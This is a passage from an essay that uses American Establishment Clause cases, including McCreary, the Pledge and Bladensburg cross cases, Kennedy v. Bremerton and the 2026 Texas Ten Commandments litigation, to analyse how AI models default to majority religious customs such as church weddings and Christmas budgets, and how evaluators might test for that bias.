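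Sometimes a developer chooses a default, for example by writing an instruction to assume American public holidays or by rewarding replies that do. The test fits this case well, because there is a text to read, usually a reason for it, and perhaps some earlier drafts.

Sometimes a developer learns of a default and keeps it. Suppose outside testers report that a model's holiday newsletters mention only Christmas, and the next version does the same. The company may like the default, or it may have had more urgent problems. To tell which, an investigator would want to know who read the report, what a fix would have cost and whether the company fixed similar faults. The Texas monument is a rough parallel, since the state accepted it as a gift and left it standing.

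Sometimes nobody at the company has noticed the default framing. Scalia's objection is much stronger here than it was in the Kentucky case, because there may be no purpose to find. A judge could still ask how the default affects readers, but could not use the purpose test to condemn or clear it. Once a tester sends the company convincing evidence, however, the company knows about the default.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) helps to place a default in one of these groups. It describes defaults as the model's "best guess" when a user or developer has stated no preference, and says they make behaviour predictable. OpenAI acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec. It treats this as a serious bug, which it may fix by changing either the behaviour or the document. Changing the document to match an accidental default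 would turn that default into a chosen one.

OpenAI's statements on neutrality are broad. *Introducing the Model Spec*, from 2024, lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the default behaviours. *Intellectual freedom by design* applies the same aim to competing political, cultural and ideological viewpoints. OpenAI has also promised never to use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to "intentionally compromise objectivity". The word "intentionally" makes that a promise about purpose, so a slant that came from the training text wouldn't break it.

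Wingate and colleagues found that the Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude hardly mention religion, so an investigator looking for a stated reason for a particular religious default would find little there. A general commitment to objectivity doesn't supply that reason, because what looks neutral from one cultural perspective may look biased from another. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues this about politics, and it is also true of ceremonies.

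### A white dress and a church

Suppose someone asks a model for a six-month plan for an 80-guest wedding and says nothing else. The plan includes booking the church, meeting the minister in the second month and ordering a white dress by the third. A real model might well leave out the church, since models seldom mention religion in everyday answers.

When asked to justify the plan, the developer says it serves most users. That is first a factual claim, and the developer needs to specify the population. A white dress is part of the majority worldview in the United States, but many brides in India and China wear red. The dress and the church also need separate evidence, because many couples who want the dress marry in a garden or a registry office.

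Suppose the developer has evidence that 55 of every 100 people who ask for a plan want a church. The other 45 have to correct a reply that assumes one. If the reply had said "book the place for the ceremony and the person who will conduct it", all 100 could have used it, and the 55 would have lost very little. A short question about the kind of ceremony would also have worked. So wanting to help most people is a reason to give a full plan, but it doesn't explain why the plan assumes a church.

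Sunday closing laws set a uniform day of rest, which requires the state to pick one day, and there is a practical case for the day on which most people already rest. The majority's habits are a weaker justification for how a model plans a wedding, which doesn't require it to pick a religion, than for an answer that has to be a single thing, such as the date of a country's next public holiday.

If the developer really aims to serve most users, the same model should stop defaulting to a church in an app sold only in India. If the developer knows where the app is sold and the model still defaults to a church, the stated purpose fits the default poorly, just as the Magna Carta's clause on fish-weirs was a poor fit for a courthouse display on the foundations of American law. That mismatch would show that serving most users was not the real reason for the default, but it wouldn't prove a religious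 motive, since neglect is the likelier cause.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) offers a partial remedy because it lets context override some defaults without an explicit instruction. If a user mentions a rabbi, for example, the response should not default to a church. The model's default still applies when the user gives no such context.

The justices in *McCreary* disagreed about whether the majority's preference should count at all. O'Connor, who voted with Souter, wrote that "we do not count heads before enforcing the First Amendment". Scalia did count them, noting that Christianity, Judaism and Islam, which all honour the Commandments, accounted for 97.7% of American believers. He acknowledged that other people have an interest in not feeling excluded, but thought national tradition had settled that conflict in the majority's favour.

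Pleasing most customers is an ordinary commercial purpose, not a religious one, so "serves most users" would normally pass the secular purpose test if it were sincere. But it doesn't answer a user who complains that the model treats weddings outside the church as exceptions. She already knows that the church is popular, and she objects that the model's assumptions about her were based on that popularity.

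### Reading a developer's revisions

*McCreary* suggests another kind of evidence, the order in which a developer changes its explanations. A company might first instruct its model to plan "traditional Christian weddings" unless told otherwise, then change this to "traditional weddings" after complaints. After more complaints, it might change the wording to "the most common kind of wedding" and explain that it wants to save users time. The model books a church under all three versions. Someone who read only the last instruction would think it was meant for efficiency, but someone who had read all three would suspect that the company had chosen church weddings first and looked for a reason later.

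OpenAI's documents make part of such a history public. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced a public repository for new versions, and the company says that written rules force it to make changes explicit. An investigator could compare the dates of revisions and complaints, then send the same wedding prompt to the models from before and after each change. The published changes to the general policy look innocent, because they don't favour any kind of wedding. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) already let developers and users override defaults, and the 2025 version added that context alone could override some of them.

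An investigator using this method could go wrong by treating every mismatch as bad faith. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so a model may lag behind a sincere revision. The document also leaves out many details of training. A default that outlasts one revision is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. The evidence is much stronger if the default outlasts several revisions and is given a new justification each time.

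A bad history need not count against a developer forever. Souter said that the counties' past did not taint everything they might do later, provided the change was genuine. The counties later argued that they had given up the religious motive, but a federal appeals court saw no real change, and in 2011 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. A developer could make a stronger case than the counties did, because anyone can rerun the old prompts and check whether the church still appears in the model's answers.

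Scalia's complaint about counties that keep quiet also applies to companies. A developer that publishes its instructions gives critics a record to search, and so risks embarrassment that a silent developer avoids. Outsiders studying a silent developer have only the model's replies, and they would need to save those from each version before the company withdraws it.

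## The Pledge of Allegiance, the Bladensburg cross and ceremonial deism

The Kentucky counties lost in the Supreme Court, but American coins have carried "In God We Trust" since the 1860s, and no court has made the government remove it. Ceremonial deism is the usual explanation for the difference.

Justice Brennan brought the term "ceremonial deism" into the case law in his dissent in the Pawtucket case, borrowing it from Eugene Rostow, a former dean of Yale Law School. Brennan thought the crèche, a model of the birth of Jesus, was unconstitutional, so he had to explain why the national motto and the Pledge of Allegiance might not be. He suggested that their references to God could be lawful because they have "lost through rote repetition any significant religious content". He did not think the crèche had lost its religious content.

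### Two words in the Pledge

Congress added "under God" to the Pledge in 1954. When President Eisenhower signed the law, he declared that schoolchildren would proclaim daily "the dedication of our nation and our people to the Almighty", according to First Things' *Establishing Free Exercise*. Michael Newdow, an atheist with a daughter in a California public school, later sued, and in 2002 a federal appeals court agreed with him that the words endorsed religion. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2004 without deciding whether the words were lawful. According to the Pew Research Center, the justices held that Newdow could not bring the case because he did not have legal custody of his daughter.

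In *Elk Grove Unified School District v. Newdow*, O'Connor (2004) would have ruled for the school on whether "under God" in the Pledge is constitutional. No other justice joined her opinion. She thought some official phrases use religious language for a secular purpose, such as making an occasion solemn, and so don't violate the Constitution at all. She refused to treat "under God" as a violation too small to matter, because she thought the Constitution makes no exception for such violations. She called the Pledge "a close question" and settled it with four factors.

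She began with history and ubiquity. People can share an understanding of a phrase's non-religious purpose only if the phrase has been around for a long time and nearly everyone knows it. Children had recited "under God" for 50 years, and Newdow's was only the third reported challenge she knew of. She found it telling that the Pledge had drawn "so little ire" when Americans had sued over a classroom story about the Hindu deity Ganesha and a public sculpture of the Aztec deity Quetzalcoatl. But people may have sued over unfamiliar gods, and rarely over the familiar one, because they notice religion mainly when it isn't their own.

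O'Connor's next factor was the absence of worship or prayer. Until then the Court had upheld only one official prayer, in the Nebraska legislature, and it had relied on two centuries of practice. She thought nobody could mistake the Pledge for worship, because teachers rather than chaplains lead it, the school district listed it under "Patriotic Observances", and no religion she knew of includes it among its texts.

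A phrase also can't qualify as ceremonial deism if it favours a particular religion. The Pledge says "under God", not "under Jesus" or "under Vishnu". O'Connor acknowledged that Buddhism isn't based on belief in a separate supreme being, but she considered the wording "a tolerable attempt" to cover everyone in a few words. The Pledge comes close to neutrality between religions, but it is much harder to call it neutral between religion and non-religion, because it doesn't cover atheists such as Newdow.

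Finally, she looked for minimal religious content. Newdow objected to two of the Pledge's 31 words, and the Pledge had existed without them for more than 50 years. A child who disliked them could skip them and still recite the rest.

Brennan and O'Connor give different reasons for letting such phrases stand, and O'Connor's opinion uses both. She wrote that any religious freight in "under God" had long since been lost, but also that the phrase invokes religion's "solemnizing power". If the words have lost their religious meaning, it is hard to see how they get their solemnity from religion. Habit might make them solemn, but then a secular phrase such as "under the stars" might have become just as solemn after 50 years of recitation.

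The first factor also favours religions whose references were established early. O'Connor wrote that people can more easily see a novel or uncommon religious reference as an endorsement. A school that introduced "under Allah" tomorrow would therefore fail on history, as well as for naming a particular faith. It could never build up the history it needed, because a court would stop the practice in the first year.

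### The cross at Bladensburg

Fifteen years later, the age of a symbol was central to the Court's decision in a case about a cross, a much more specific religious symbol. In 1918, residents of Prince George's County, Maryland, formed a committee to build a memorial to local men killed in the First World War. Ten of its members were mothers of dead soldiers, and most donors gave between 25 cents and a dollar. The committee chose a cross but ran out of money, and the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, finished the work in 1925. The memorial is a 32-foot Latin cross on a pedestal, about 40 feet tall in total, with a plaque naming 49 men. A busy junction grew up around it, and in 1961 a state commission took over the cross and the land.

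The American Humanist Association complained to the commission in 2012 and then sued. A federal appeals court ruled against the cross. It doubted that the cross's age was much of a defence, and said that perhaps "the longer a violation persists, the greater the affront".

The Supreme Court reversed, seven to two. Alito (2019), in *American Legion v. American Humanist Association*, gave four reasons for presuming that old monuments, symbols and practices are lawful:

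- Judges often can't discover why people who died long ago put up a monument.
- A monument collects new purposes. The commission, for example, wanted to preserve a historic site and manage traffic.
- The message can change too. The Red Cross took its emblem from the Swiss flag, whose cross was originally religious, and now uses it in countries with few Christians.
- Once people have grown attached to a symbol, taking it down may look hostile to religion.

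Alito illustrated the last two reasons with place names. Few people think California conveys a religious message by keeping the names San Francisco and Santa Barbara, but people would see a message if the state renamed them all. "Familiarity itself can become a reason for preservation," he wrote. He added that keeping an old symbol is quite different from putting up a new one.

The place names make a strong case, but the cross is less like them than Alito suggested. He wrote that nobody can know for certain what the people responsible were thinking, yet his own opinion quotes the fundraising form, which opened with "trusting in God, the Supreme Ruler of the Universe", and a dedication speech that called the cross "symbolic of Calvary", where Jesus died. Some who approve of the result also criticize Alito's reliance on age. Gaylord, in *Neutrality Without a Tape Measure*, argues that government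 may acknowledge religion without coercing anyone, however long it has done so. Justice Neil Gorsuch likewise wrote that what matters about a display is "not its age but its compliance with ageless principles".

Ginsburg (2019) dissented, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor. She argued that a cross on a grave means that a Christian lies there, and that building a larger one for a whole county doesn't make it universal. A cross is the wrong memorial for Jewish soldiers, just as a Star of David would be for Christian ones. She also disputed that the cross was ever a standard war memorial. Of 948 outdoor sculptures in the United States commemorating the First World War, only 40, or about 4%, incorporate a cross, and the majority could list just seven free-standing ones. She thought the state could move the Bladensburg cross to private land or transfer the site to a private owner instead of demolishing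 it.

One of Ginsburg's footnotes describes a decision much like a model's default framing. In the American cemeteries in Europe, crosses marked the graves of identified Christians and Stars of David marked those of identified Jews. For unidentified soldiers, the commission in charge at first used both markers in proportion to the known dead. It later decided to put a cross on every unidentified grave, for fear that a Star of David might mark the grave of an unknown Christian.

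About 3,500 (3%) of the 116,000 Americans who died in the war were Jewish. Suppose that 1,000 unidentified soldiers included the same share of Jews and that the rest were Christians. If the commission placed 30 stars at random, about 29 Jewish soldiers would lie under crosses and about 29 Christians under stars, making 58 mistakes. If it used only crosses, it would make 30 mistakes, one for each Jewish soldier. Always guessing the majority is therefore more accurate, but it puts all the errors on the minority. The plain marble slabs that the War Department first proposed would have avoided both kinds of error.

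### Empty of religion to whom?

About a decade before the Bladensburg ruling, the Court heard a case about another war memorial cross, in the Mojave Desert. Justice Scalia remarked that the cross was the most common symbol of the resting place of the dead. Peter Eliasberg, the lawyer arguing against the cross, whose father and grandfather were Jewish veterans, replied that he had been in Jewish cemeteries and had never seen a cross on a Jew's tombstone. Schragger and Schwartzman retell the exchange in *Establishment Clause Inversion in the Bladensburg Cross Case* and observe that seven justices have now adopted Scalia's view, which people in the courtroom had laughed at.

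They object most to a change of viewpoint halfway through Alito's argument. He first plays down the religious meaning of the cross, then asks how its removal would look to the people who want to keep it. He doesn't give the same weight at either step to how the standing cross looks to people of other faiths.

Caroline Mala Corbin makes a broader version of this criticism in *Ceremonial Deism and the Reasonable Religious Outsider*. She starts with early American rulings on sexual harassment, in which judges asked whether a "reasonable person" would find a workplace hostile. Feminist critics replied that this person was a reasonable man, who might see harmless banter where many women saw a threat. Corbin argues that the person who finds "In God We Trust" unobjectionable is likewise too often the "reasonable Christian" whom Dorsen and Sims found in O'Connor's Pawtucket opinion. She argues that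 courts should instead take the viewpoint of a reasonable religious outsider.

Not all Christians find these symbols empty. Ginsburg quotes a brief in which Christian and Jewish groups called the attempt to secularise the cross "deeply offensive" to Christians who think seriously about it. People who grew up with a symbol and stopped paying attention to it may be the most likely to see nothing religious in it, but it may still affect them more than they suppose. The Conversation's *Yes, retailers exploit Christmas, but their decorations still evoke religious spirit* describes research in which Christmas symbols, even a secular one, made customers with a Christian upbringing more forgiving of poor service.

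The main reply to all this is about social peace. *No More Old Symbol Cases*, an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that crosses and nativity scenes cause less sectarian tension than the prospect of a Supreme Court victory for one side in a cultural conflict. Removing such symbols does anger people. *'Tis the Season* (Long, 2023) describes the yearly American controversy over a supposed "War on Christmas", in which commentators publicise real and imagined slights to the holiday. In 2022 a Fox News host asked why Christmas was "being cancelled".

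This is a good reason to leave an old memorial where it is, especially one that families once treated as a gravestone. As a general principle it is troubling, because it rewards groups large enough to cause conflict, and a few Jewish or Hindu families who feel excluded will rarely cause any. *The Cross Case and Religious Liberty and Equality* (Berg, 2019) seems about right in arguing that the ruling did some damage to religious equality but avoided much more, because most of the justices in the majority relied on the age of the cross.

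### A twelve-inch Christmas tree

Judges on both sides were guessing how religious symbols affect people. In 2010, Michael Schmitt, a psychologist at Simon Fraser University, and his colleagues tested one example, a 12-inch Christmas tree. Live Science's *Christmas Trees Are Surprisingly Depressing for Some* describes how students who didn't know the study was about Christmas filled in questionnaires about themselves, either in a room with the tree or in a plain one.

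The first experiment, held around Christmas, had 30 students who celebrated the holiday and 22 who did not. They had answered questions about their holidays months earlier, so the researchers didn't need to raise the subject during the experiment. The second had 47 Christians, 19 Sikhs and 16 Buddhists. In both experiments, the students outside the tradition reported fewer positive feelings and less self-assurance when the Christmas tree was present. The tree mostly improved the mood of the other students, though those who celebrated Christmas also reported more guilt.

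The researchers' abstract, which *Just Say No to Christmas Displays?* reproduces, attributes the effect on non-Christians in the second experiment to their feeling less included. The Christians' mood improved, but according to Metro US's *Does festive decor put a damper on cheer?*, the tree did not change how included they felt. Nearly everything O'Connor wrote about outsiders and insiders assumed an effect on feelings of inclusion, which appeared here only among the outsiders.

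Afterwards, the researchers explained the study and asked the students how the tree might have affected their mood. Both groups thought Christmas decorations would make them happier. This is a problem for O'Connor's inference from how few lawsuits there have been about the Pledge. When people don't complain about a symbol, it may be either because it does them no harm or because they haven't noticed what it does.

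These were small experiments at one university. If the 22 students who didn't celebrate Christmas were split evenly, only 11 of them sat with the tree. The questionnaires measured feelings during a short visit, which might fade soon afterwards. The researchers also did not test how a menorah or a Diwali lamp would affect Christians. The results are reason to doubt that familiar symbols are harmless, but they can't establish how much harm the symbols do.

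### A crucifix in Italy and a prayer in Quebec

Courts outside the United States have ruled on majority customs without treating them as secular. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Lautsi and Others v. Italy*, a mother who wanted a secular education for her two children objected to the crucifixes in their state school. A chamber of the court unanimously agreed with her in 2009. ASIL's *Towards a Less Secular Europe?* reports that the Grand Chamber, the court's highest body, reversed that ruling by fifteen votes to two in March 2011.

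The judges accepted that a crucifix is above all a religious symbol and that Italy's rules gave the majority religion "preponderant visibility" in schools, but they found no violation. Because European countries have different histories, the court left each one considerable freedom over whether to continue a tradition, as long as it did not indoctrinate pupils. The judges also called a crucifix on a wall "an essentially passive symbol", with less influence than teaching or taking part in worship. They noted the government's assurance that schools allowed headscarves and often marked Ramadan. They had no evidence that the crucifix affected pupils' beliefs. Schmitt's experiments measured mood and belonging, so they wouldn't have provided that evidence.

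Four years later, by contrast, the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a city council's practice of opening meetings with a prayer, in *Mouvement laïque québécois v. Saguenay (City)* (2015). A by-law in Saguenay, Quebec, set out the prayer. Religion Clause's *Canadian Supreme Court Rejects Prayer At City Council Meetings* (2015) explains that the words were non-sectarian on their face, but that the mayor and other councillors also made the sign of the cross and named the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit. In a passage reproduced in *City Council cannot start with prayer* (2015), the court held that the state must "neither favour nor hinder any particular belief", and that this applies equally to non-belief. A year earlier, the US Supreme Court had allowed a town in New York to open its meetings with mostly Christian prayers.

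Mahoney (2015) thought the Canadian ruling seemed to close the public square to religious faith. Ginn (2015), in *Mouvement laïque québécois v Saguenay (City)*, pointed out that the court distinguished a neutral state from a completely secular society. Ginn's reading is more persuasive, because a ban on official prayer at a meeting doesn't stop councillors or residents from praying elsewhere. Sirota (2015), in *Amen*, reported within a week of the decision that it was already having an effect across Canada.

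Saguenay's prayer and Italy's crucifix show why O'Connor needed more than one factor. The prayer was worded generally enough to avoid naming a religion, but it was still a prayer. The crucifix plainly belonged to one faith, even though nobody was asked to worship.

### From "goodbye" to a suggested prayer

O'Connor wrote her factors for governments, but the table applies them, by analogy, to a model's defaults.

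| Default | Old and common? | Worship or prayer? | Particular religion? | Religious content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thursday", "goodbye", "San Francisco" | Yes | No | Only in origin | Almost none in ordinary use |
| BC and AD | Yes | No | Christianity | Two letters |
| Christmas gifts in a December budget | Yes in the United States, less so elsewhere | No | Christianity | A religious holiday, mainly its secular customs |
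| "Say a prayer for her" to someone in mourning | Yes among many believers | Yes | Not necessarily | The whole suggestion |

The words in the first row are the easiest to accept. Thursday is Thor's day, "goodbye" comes from "God be with ye", and San Francisco is named after a saint, but people of every religion use all three without any religious thought. Early Quakers objected to the pagan names of the weekdays and numbered the days instead, but a model that did the same today would only confuse people.

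Date labels are a little harder to judge. BC means "before Christ" and AD stands for the Latin for "in the year of the Lord", so they fail O'Connor's requirement not to favour one religion. BCE and CE keep the same year numbers, which nearly everybody needs for practical reasons, and are just as easy to write. But some Christians see the change as a deliberate removal of Christ, which is similar to Alito's concern about removing monuments. A model should follow the notation a user has already chosen. If the user hasn't chosen one, the model has to pick, and neither choice does much harm.

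Suppose someone asks for help with a December household budget, gives no other details, and gets a reply that includes $400 for Christmas presents and $60 for a tree. These lines aren't worship, and the user can delete them and keep the rest. O'Connor saw the same advantage in a phrase short enough to skip. A holiday schedule that arranged the whole month around Christmas would be harder to fix. But including even those two lines means assuming that the user celebrates Christmas, whereas "banks in the United States close on December 25" is a fact about a named country. A line for "gifts or celebrations, if you have any planned" would be just as useful to a Christian and more useful to a Sikh.

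O'Connor's first factor is a poor guide to the Christmas budget, because it makes the assumption easy to excuse on the ground that the holiday is so common. The holiday's frequency in training text probably produced the assumption, and if that frequency also justifies it, almost any default that follows a majority worldview will pass. The commission that put crosses on all the unidentified graves could have made the same defence.

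Alito's presumption in favor of old monuments helps a developer even less. Christmas is old, but a model writes each budget afresh, so a developer can change future budgets without removing a local landmark. Alito's worry about hostility to religion would apply instead if a user asked for a Christmas budget and the model replaced "Christmas" with "the winter season". A budget is also not a passive symbol like the crucifix in *Lautsi*, because it advises the user on what to do.

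A developer could still use part of O'Connor's first factor by applying her reason for it. She valued age and ubiquity because they can produce a shared understanding that a phrase has a non-religious purpose. The developer could therefore check whether people outside the tradition use the phrase that way themselves. Hindus and atheists routinely say "goodbye", so it passes this test more clearly than the Christmas tree, which only some of them buy. A lack of complaints would be weaker evidence, because Schmitt's students were so bad at predicting their own reactions.

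The factors lead to the clearest result for the suggested prayer. A model that tells a grieving user to "say a prayer for her" has proposed an act of worship, and O'Connor would have allowed that only in the most extraordinary circumstances. A sentence such as "some people find comfort in prayer or in talking to clergy" is different because it describes an option. Ginsburg drew a similar line when she wrote that a history teacher who discusses the Protestant Reformation is educating pupils, not trying to convert them.

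Each of the four factors for ceremonial deism was designed to decide whether a religious reference may stay, so a model that never mentions prayer or clergy would easily pass them all. They cannot be used to judge the opposite complaint, that a model's advice on grief leaves religion out.

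## Kennedy v. Bremerton: what is left of the tests, and whether they reach a private company

In Kennedy v. Bremerton (2022), a football coach argued that a public school district had been so anxious to avoid endorsing religion that it punished him for praying. The Supreme Court ruled for him and declared that the Lemon test and the endorsement test no longer applied.

Joseph Kennedy became an assistant coach at Bremerton High School, in Washington State, in 2008. After each game he prayed at the fifty-yard line, at first alone and later with players from both teams. Collis writes that some of what Kennedy said there could be called sermons. Kennedy also led prayers in the locker room, a custom he had inherited from earlier coaches. The district found out after about seven years, when an opposing team praised it for allowing the prayers. Officials worried that the school would appear to support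 the prayers and that players might feel they had to join in. They offered Kennedy a private place to pray, or the field once the spectators had left. When he kept praying as before, the district put him on paid leave, and he did not reapply after his contract ran out.

The Court ruled six to three for Kennedy. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, described Kennedy's prayers as quiet and personal, said at a time when staff were free to check email or phone a restaurant. The lower courts had relied on what an objective observer would think of a coach praying at midfield. Gorsuch wrote that the Court had "long ago abandoned Lemon and its endorsement test offshoot".

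Justice Sotomayor's dissent described the facts differently. She wrote that Kennedy had prayed demonstratively with students for years and, unusually, included photographs of him surrounded by players. She also thought students had felt pressure to take part.

Much of this disagreement was about how far back to look, as it had been in the Kentucky courthouse case. By the time of the lawsuit, Kennedy had agreed to stop the locker-room prayers and to stop leading students in prayer aloud, and he was asking only to say a brief, quiet prayer after the game. Collis defends the majority on this point, arguing that it would have been strange to decide the case on prayers Kennedy had given up. That is a good reason to let him pray alone in future, but a weaker answer to Sotomayor's worry about the players, who would remember the earlier prayers when they saw him kneel in the same place.

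### Several kinds of history

In place of the old tests, Gorsuch told judges to interpret the Establishment Clause by "reference to historical practices and understandings". Collis finds at least three methods in his paragraph explaining this. A judge might look to practices that Americans have accepted since the founding, what the founders understood, or what the clause's words meant to the public that ratified them.

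These methods can give different answers. Congress has paid chaplains to lead prayers since 1789, but James Madison, who drafted the First Amendment, later wrote that the chaplaincies violated it.

Some courts and scholars see a more definite rule in one of the opinion's footnotes. The footnote cites a 2003 article by Michael McConnell, who had called the endorsement test circular in 1985. The article describes the typical features, or "hallmarks", of the established churches that the founders knew. These courts and scholars read the footnote to mean that a government act is lawful unless it has one of those features. Collis remarks that if this is the new test, Gorsuch made it very hard to find.

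In *The New Establishment Clause Hallmarks Test*, Koppelman objects that this turns a list of examples into a complete definition. He points out that McConnell's own research concluded more broadly that government may not use its power to instil a shared creed in its citizens. Koppelman compares the hallmarks reading to *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that allowed racial segregation. He argues that in both cases the judges took the most obvious examples of a wrong and permitted everything that didn't look like them.

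He is right that a list of what established churches did doesn't explain why it was wrong. But his broader principle would require a judge to decide when a government is promoting a set of beliefs, which is close to deciding whether it has endorsed them.

### Posters in Texas classrooms

A 2025 Texas law tested the new approach by requiring every public school classroom to display the Ten Commandments. The poster must be at least 16 by 20 inches, hang in a conspicuous place and contain no other text. Parents of several religions sued, including two rabbis and a Christian minister. A federal judge blocked the law, mainly because it had no secular purpose, and suggested that Texas might post the five moral precepts of Buddhism instead.

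In April 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, reversed the lower court in *Nathan v. Alamo Heights Independent School District*, with all 17 participating judges sitting together. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan's majority opinion began with *Stone v. Graham*, the 1980 decision against Kentucky's classroom posters. He wrote that *Stone* had rested entirely on *Lemon* and so had no remaining basis once *Lemon* was gone. He then compared the Texas law with the established churches of the late eighteenth century. Governments with established churches typically made people attend the official church, controlled its doctrine, punished dissenters, collected religious taxes and gave churches public duties. The Texas law does none of this. Duncan also defined coercion narrowly, as government pressure to take part in religious worship, and held that a poster on a wall did not qualify.

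The vote was nine to eight. In one of the dissents quoted by the law blog Religion Clause (2026), Judge Irma Ramirez, joined by six others, pointed out that *Kennedy* never mentioned *Stone* and argued that a lower court must follow a Supreme Court decision until the Supreme Court overrules it. She also thought the posters were coercive, because children have to attend school and would face scripture "all day every day".

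History doesn't clearly favour Texas either. Collis cites Mark Storslee and Michael Helfand, who studied the laws that once made people go to church. They argue that the founding generation thought government had no authority to create a captive audience for religious teaching. Students in a classroom with a compulsory poster can fairly be called such an audience.

Three weeks before the Texas ruling, a federal judge in Arkansas ordered the state to remove a Ten Commandments monument from its Capitol grounds. The monument was identical to the one in Texas that the Supreme Court allowed in 2005. According to Religion Clause, the judge noted that the Arkansas monument was new, that opponents had sued promptly, and that a church and a Christian film studio had provided much of the money. She also found that the legislature's stated purpose was simply to commemorate the Commandments. So four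 years after *Kennedy*, a monument's age and the purpose behind it could still decide a case.

The Supreme Court has not settled the matter. The Associated Press, in *Supreme Court asked to review Texas law* (2026), reported that on 17 August 2026 the Texas parents' side asked the Court to review the law, in a state that educates about 5.5 million students. In November the outgoing Texas attorney general urged the Court not to take the case, arguing in part that his elected successor had promised not to defend the law (quoted in Mehta, 2026, *Texas' new attorney general won't defend the Ten Commandments-in-Classrooms law*). Schneider (2026), in *Supreme Court likely to wait until next year*, did not expect the Court to decide before 2027 whether to hear the case.

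The answer will matter beyond Texas, because five states now require or authorise such displays in schools (Walsh, 2026, *Ten Commandments in Classrooms*). A court order blocks the Arkansas law in the districts that families sued, and an appeals panel heard arguments about it in September (Hahn, 2026, *Arkansas families urge appellate court to block 10 Commandments law*).

### The rule against preferring a denomination

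The rule against government favouring some religious groups over others has survived these changes. *Larson v. Valente* (1982) concerned a Minnesota law that made charities register and report their finances. The law excused religious groups only if they raised more than half their money from their own members. It named no faith, but it favoured long-established churches over newer ones that collected from the public, such as the Unification Church. The Supreme Court held that this preference did not closely fit any compelling interest.

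In 2025 the Court applied the rule unanimously in *Catholic Charities Bureau v. Wisconsin*. Wisconsin exempted some religious organisations from its unemployment tax, but the state's highest court had refused the exemption to a Catholic charity, partly because the charity served people of all faiths and didn't try to convert them. The justices saw this as a preference between religions, because whether to seek converts while feeding the poor is a religious choice.

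Both cases offer a useful analogy for judging a model, because in each the preference lay in a criterion that sounded neutral. Suppose a developer instructs a model to mention religious support to grieving users only where a religion has "trained professional clergy". It names no religion, but it covers Catholics and leaves out many Quakers, whose meetings have no paid ministers. An investigator could detect this with a *reversed prompt pair*, two prompts that differ only in which group fills which role. For example, one user has left Catholicism for a Quaker meeting, the other has done the reverse, and both ask where to turn after a death.

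A developer could still defend some differences. A reply to a diabetic user about fasting should probably say more about Ramadan than about Lent, since going without water all day is particularly risky for them. But the rule doesn't help users who complain that a model ignores religion altogether.

### Whether an abandoned test can still guide an evaluation

The endorsement test is no longer law, but some of the reasons for dropping it concern what judges may do, so they don't count against using it to evaluate a model.

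The majority in *Kennedy* thought the old tests strayed from the Constitution's original meaning. That is a serious objection when a judge uses the tests to strike down a state's law, but it doesn't apply to a researcher who uses them to compare chatbots, since she isn't interpreting the Constitution and can't strike down laws.

Gorsuch also rejected what he called a "modified heckler's veto", in which one person's discomfort lets a court forbid another person's religious activity. Most of this objection also concerns power, because a poor score on an evaluation doesn't stop anyone from praying. But part of it still applies, because a developer that deleted every religious reference that any tester objected to would produce the silence on religion that Wingate and colleagues criticise.

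Inconsistency is a fault in the test itself. The Fifth Circuit lists conflicting decisions on nativity scenes, menorahs and city seals. At one time a state could supply religious schools with books but not maps, and Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan asked whether it could supply atlases. An evaluation with such inconsistent results would be worthless, and Sisk and Heise's figures on judges' votes suggest that this is a real risk.

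O'Connor had to give one answer about one crèche, but an evaluator can write down beforehand what the observer knows and which population he represents, send the same prompt hundreds of times, and publish how often the people scoring the replies disagreed. Although McConnell's complaint that the observer shares the judge's assumptions still applies, readers can see those assumptions, change them, and run the evaluation again.

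Critics also say the old doctrine had a secular slant. The Fifth Circuit quotes the legal scholar Gerard Bradley, who called secularism "the beating heart of *Lemon*". The tests as written also protected religion from official disfavour, but nearly all the well-known cases involved a religious symbol that somebody wanted removed. A researcher who borrowed only from those cases would check whether a model adds religious content, such as Christmas trees in newsletters, but not whether it leaves religion out, such as by failing to mention clergy in advice on grief.

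### Trying the newer tests on a model

No court or researcher appears to have applied the newer tests to a model, so this too is an argument by analogy.

The nearest thing a model has to historical practice is the text it was trained on. A newsletter about Christmas and a wedding in a church would both pass a test based on that text, but the reasoning would be as circular as excusing the Christmas budget because the holiday is common. The test would also penalise communities that have published little or that write mostly in languages that are scarce online.

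An evaluator could use a better record, such as a survey of how couples in India marry, to help show whether a default suits users there. But this would no longer be a test of history, because the survey measures the current majority worldview in India.

The hallmarks reading has the opposite fault, because no chatbot could fail it. A model that ended every reply about grief by declaring one church the only true one would still pass, because it would collect no taxes, punish no dissenters and force nobody to attend a service. Koppelman's broader principle would rule out this model's replies, but it wouldn't settle the case of the Christmas newsletter.

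A coercion test is more useful, though most defaults would pass it too. Collis explains that the Court's coercion cases have often involved compelled attendance, a captive audience and no real way to avoid a religious exercise. Few chatbot users are in that position. For example, a couple who receive a plan for a church wedding can ask for one without a church.

They can do this only because they know what kind of wedding they want, whereas the reader in Berlin may not notice that the unemployment rules she was given are American. Even an obvious default can become tiresome if the same people have to correct it in every new conversation while everyone else gets a suitable answer right away.

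Some products give users much more freedom to change a default than others do. A public school might make ten-year-olds practise arithmetic with an AI tutor whose vendor has locked the instructions so that every problem in spring is about Easter eggs. A Muslim pupil couldn't rewrite the instructions, choose another tutor or leave the lesson. Duncan would presumably see no coercion, since counting eggs isn't worship. Ramirez's point about compulsory attendance would apply, although Easter eggs are much less religious than scripture. Whatever a court would decide, the locked tutor is worse than a chatbot that makes the same assumption but drops it on request. An evaluator could therefore find a default by some other means, then use coercion to judge how serious it is.

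### The company is not a government

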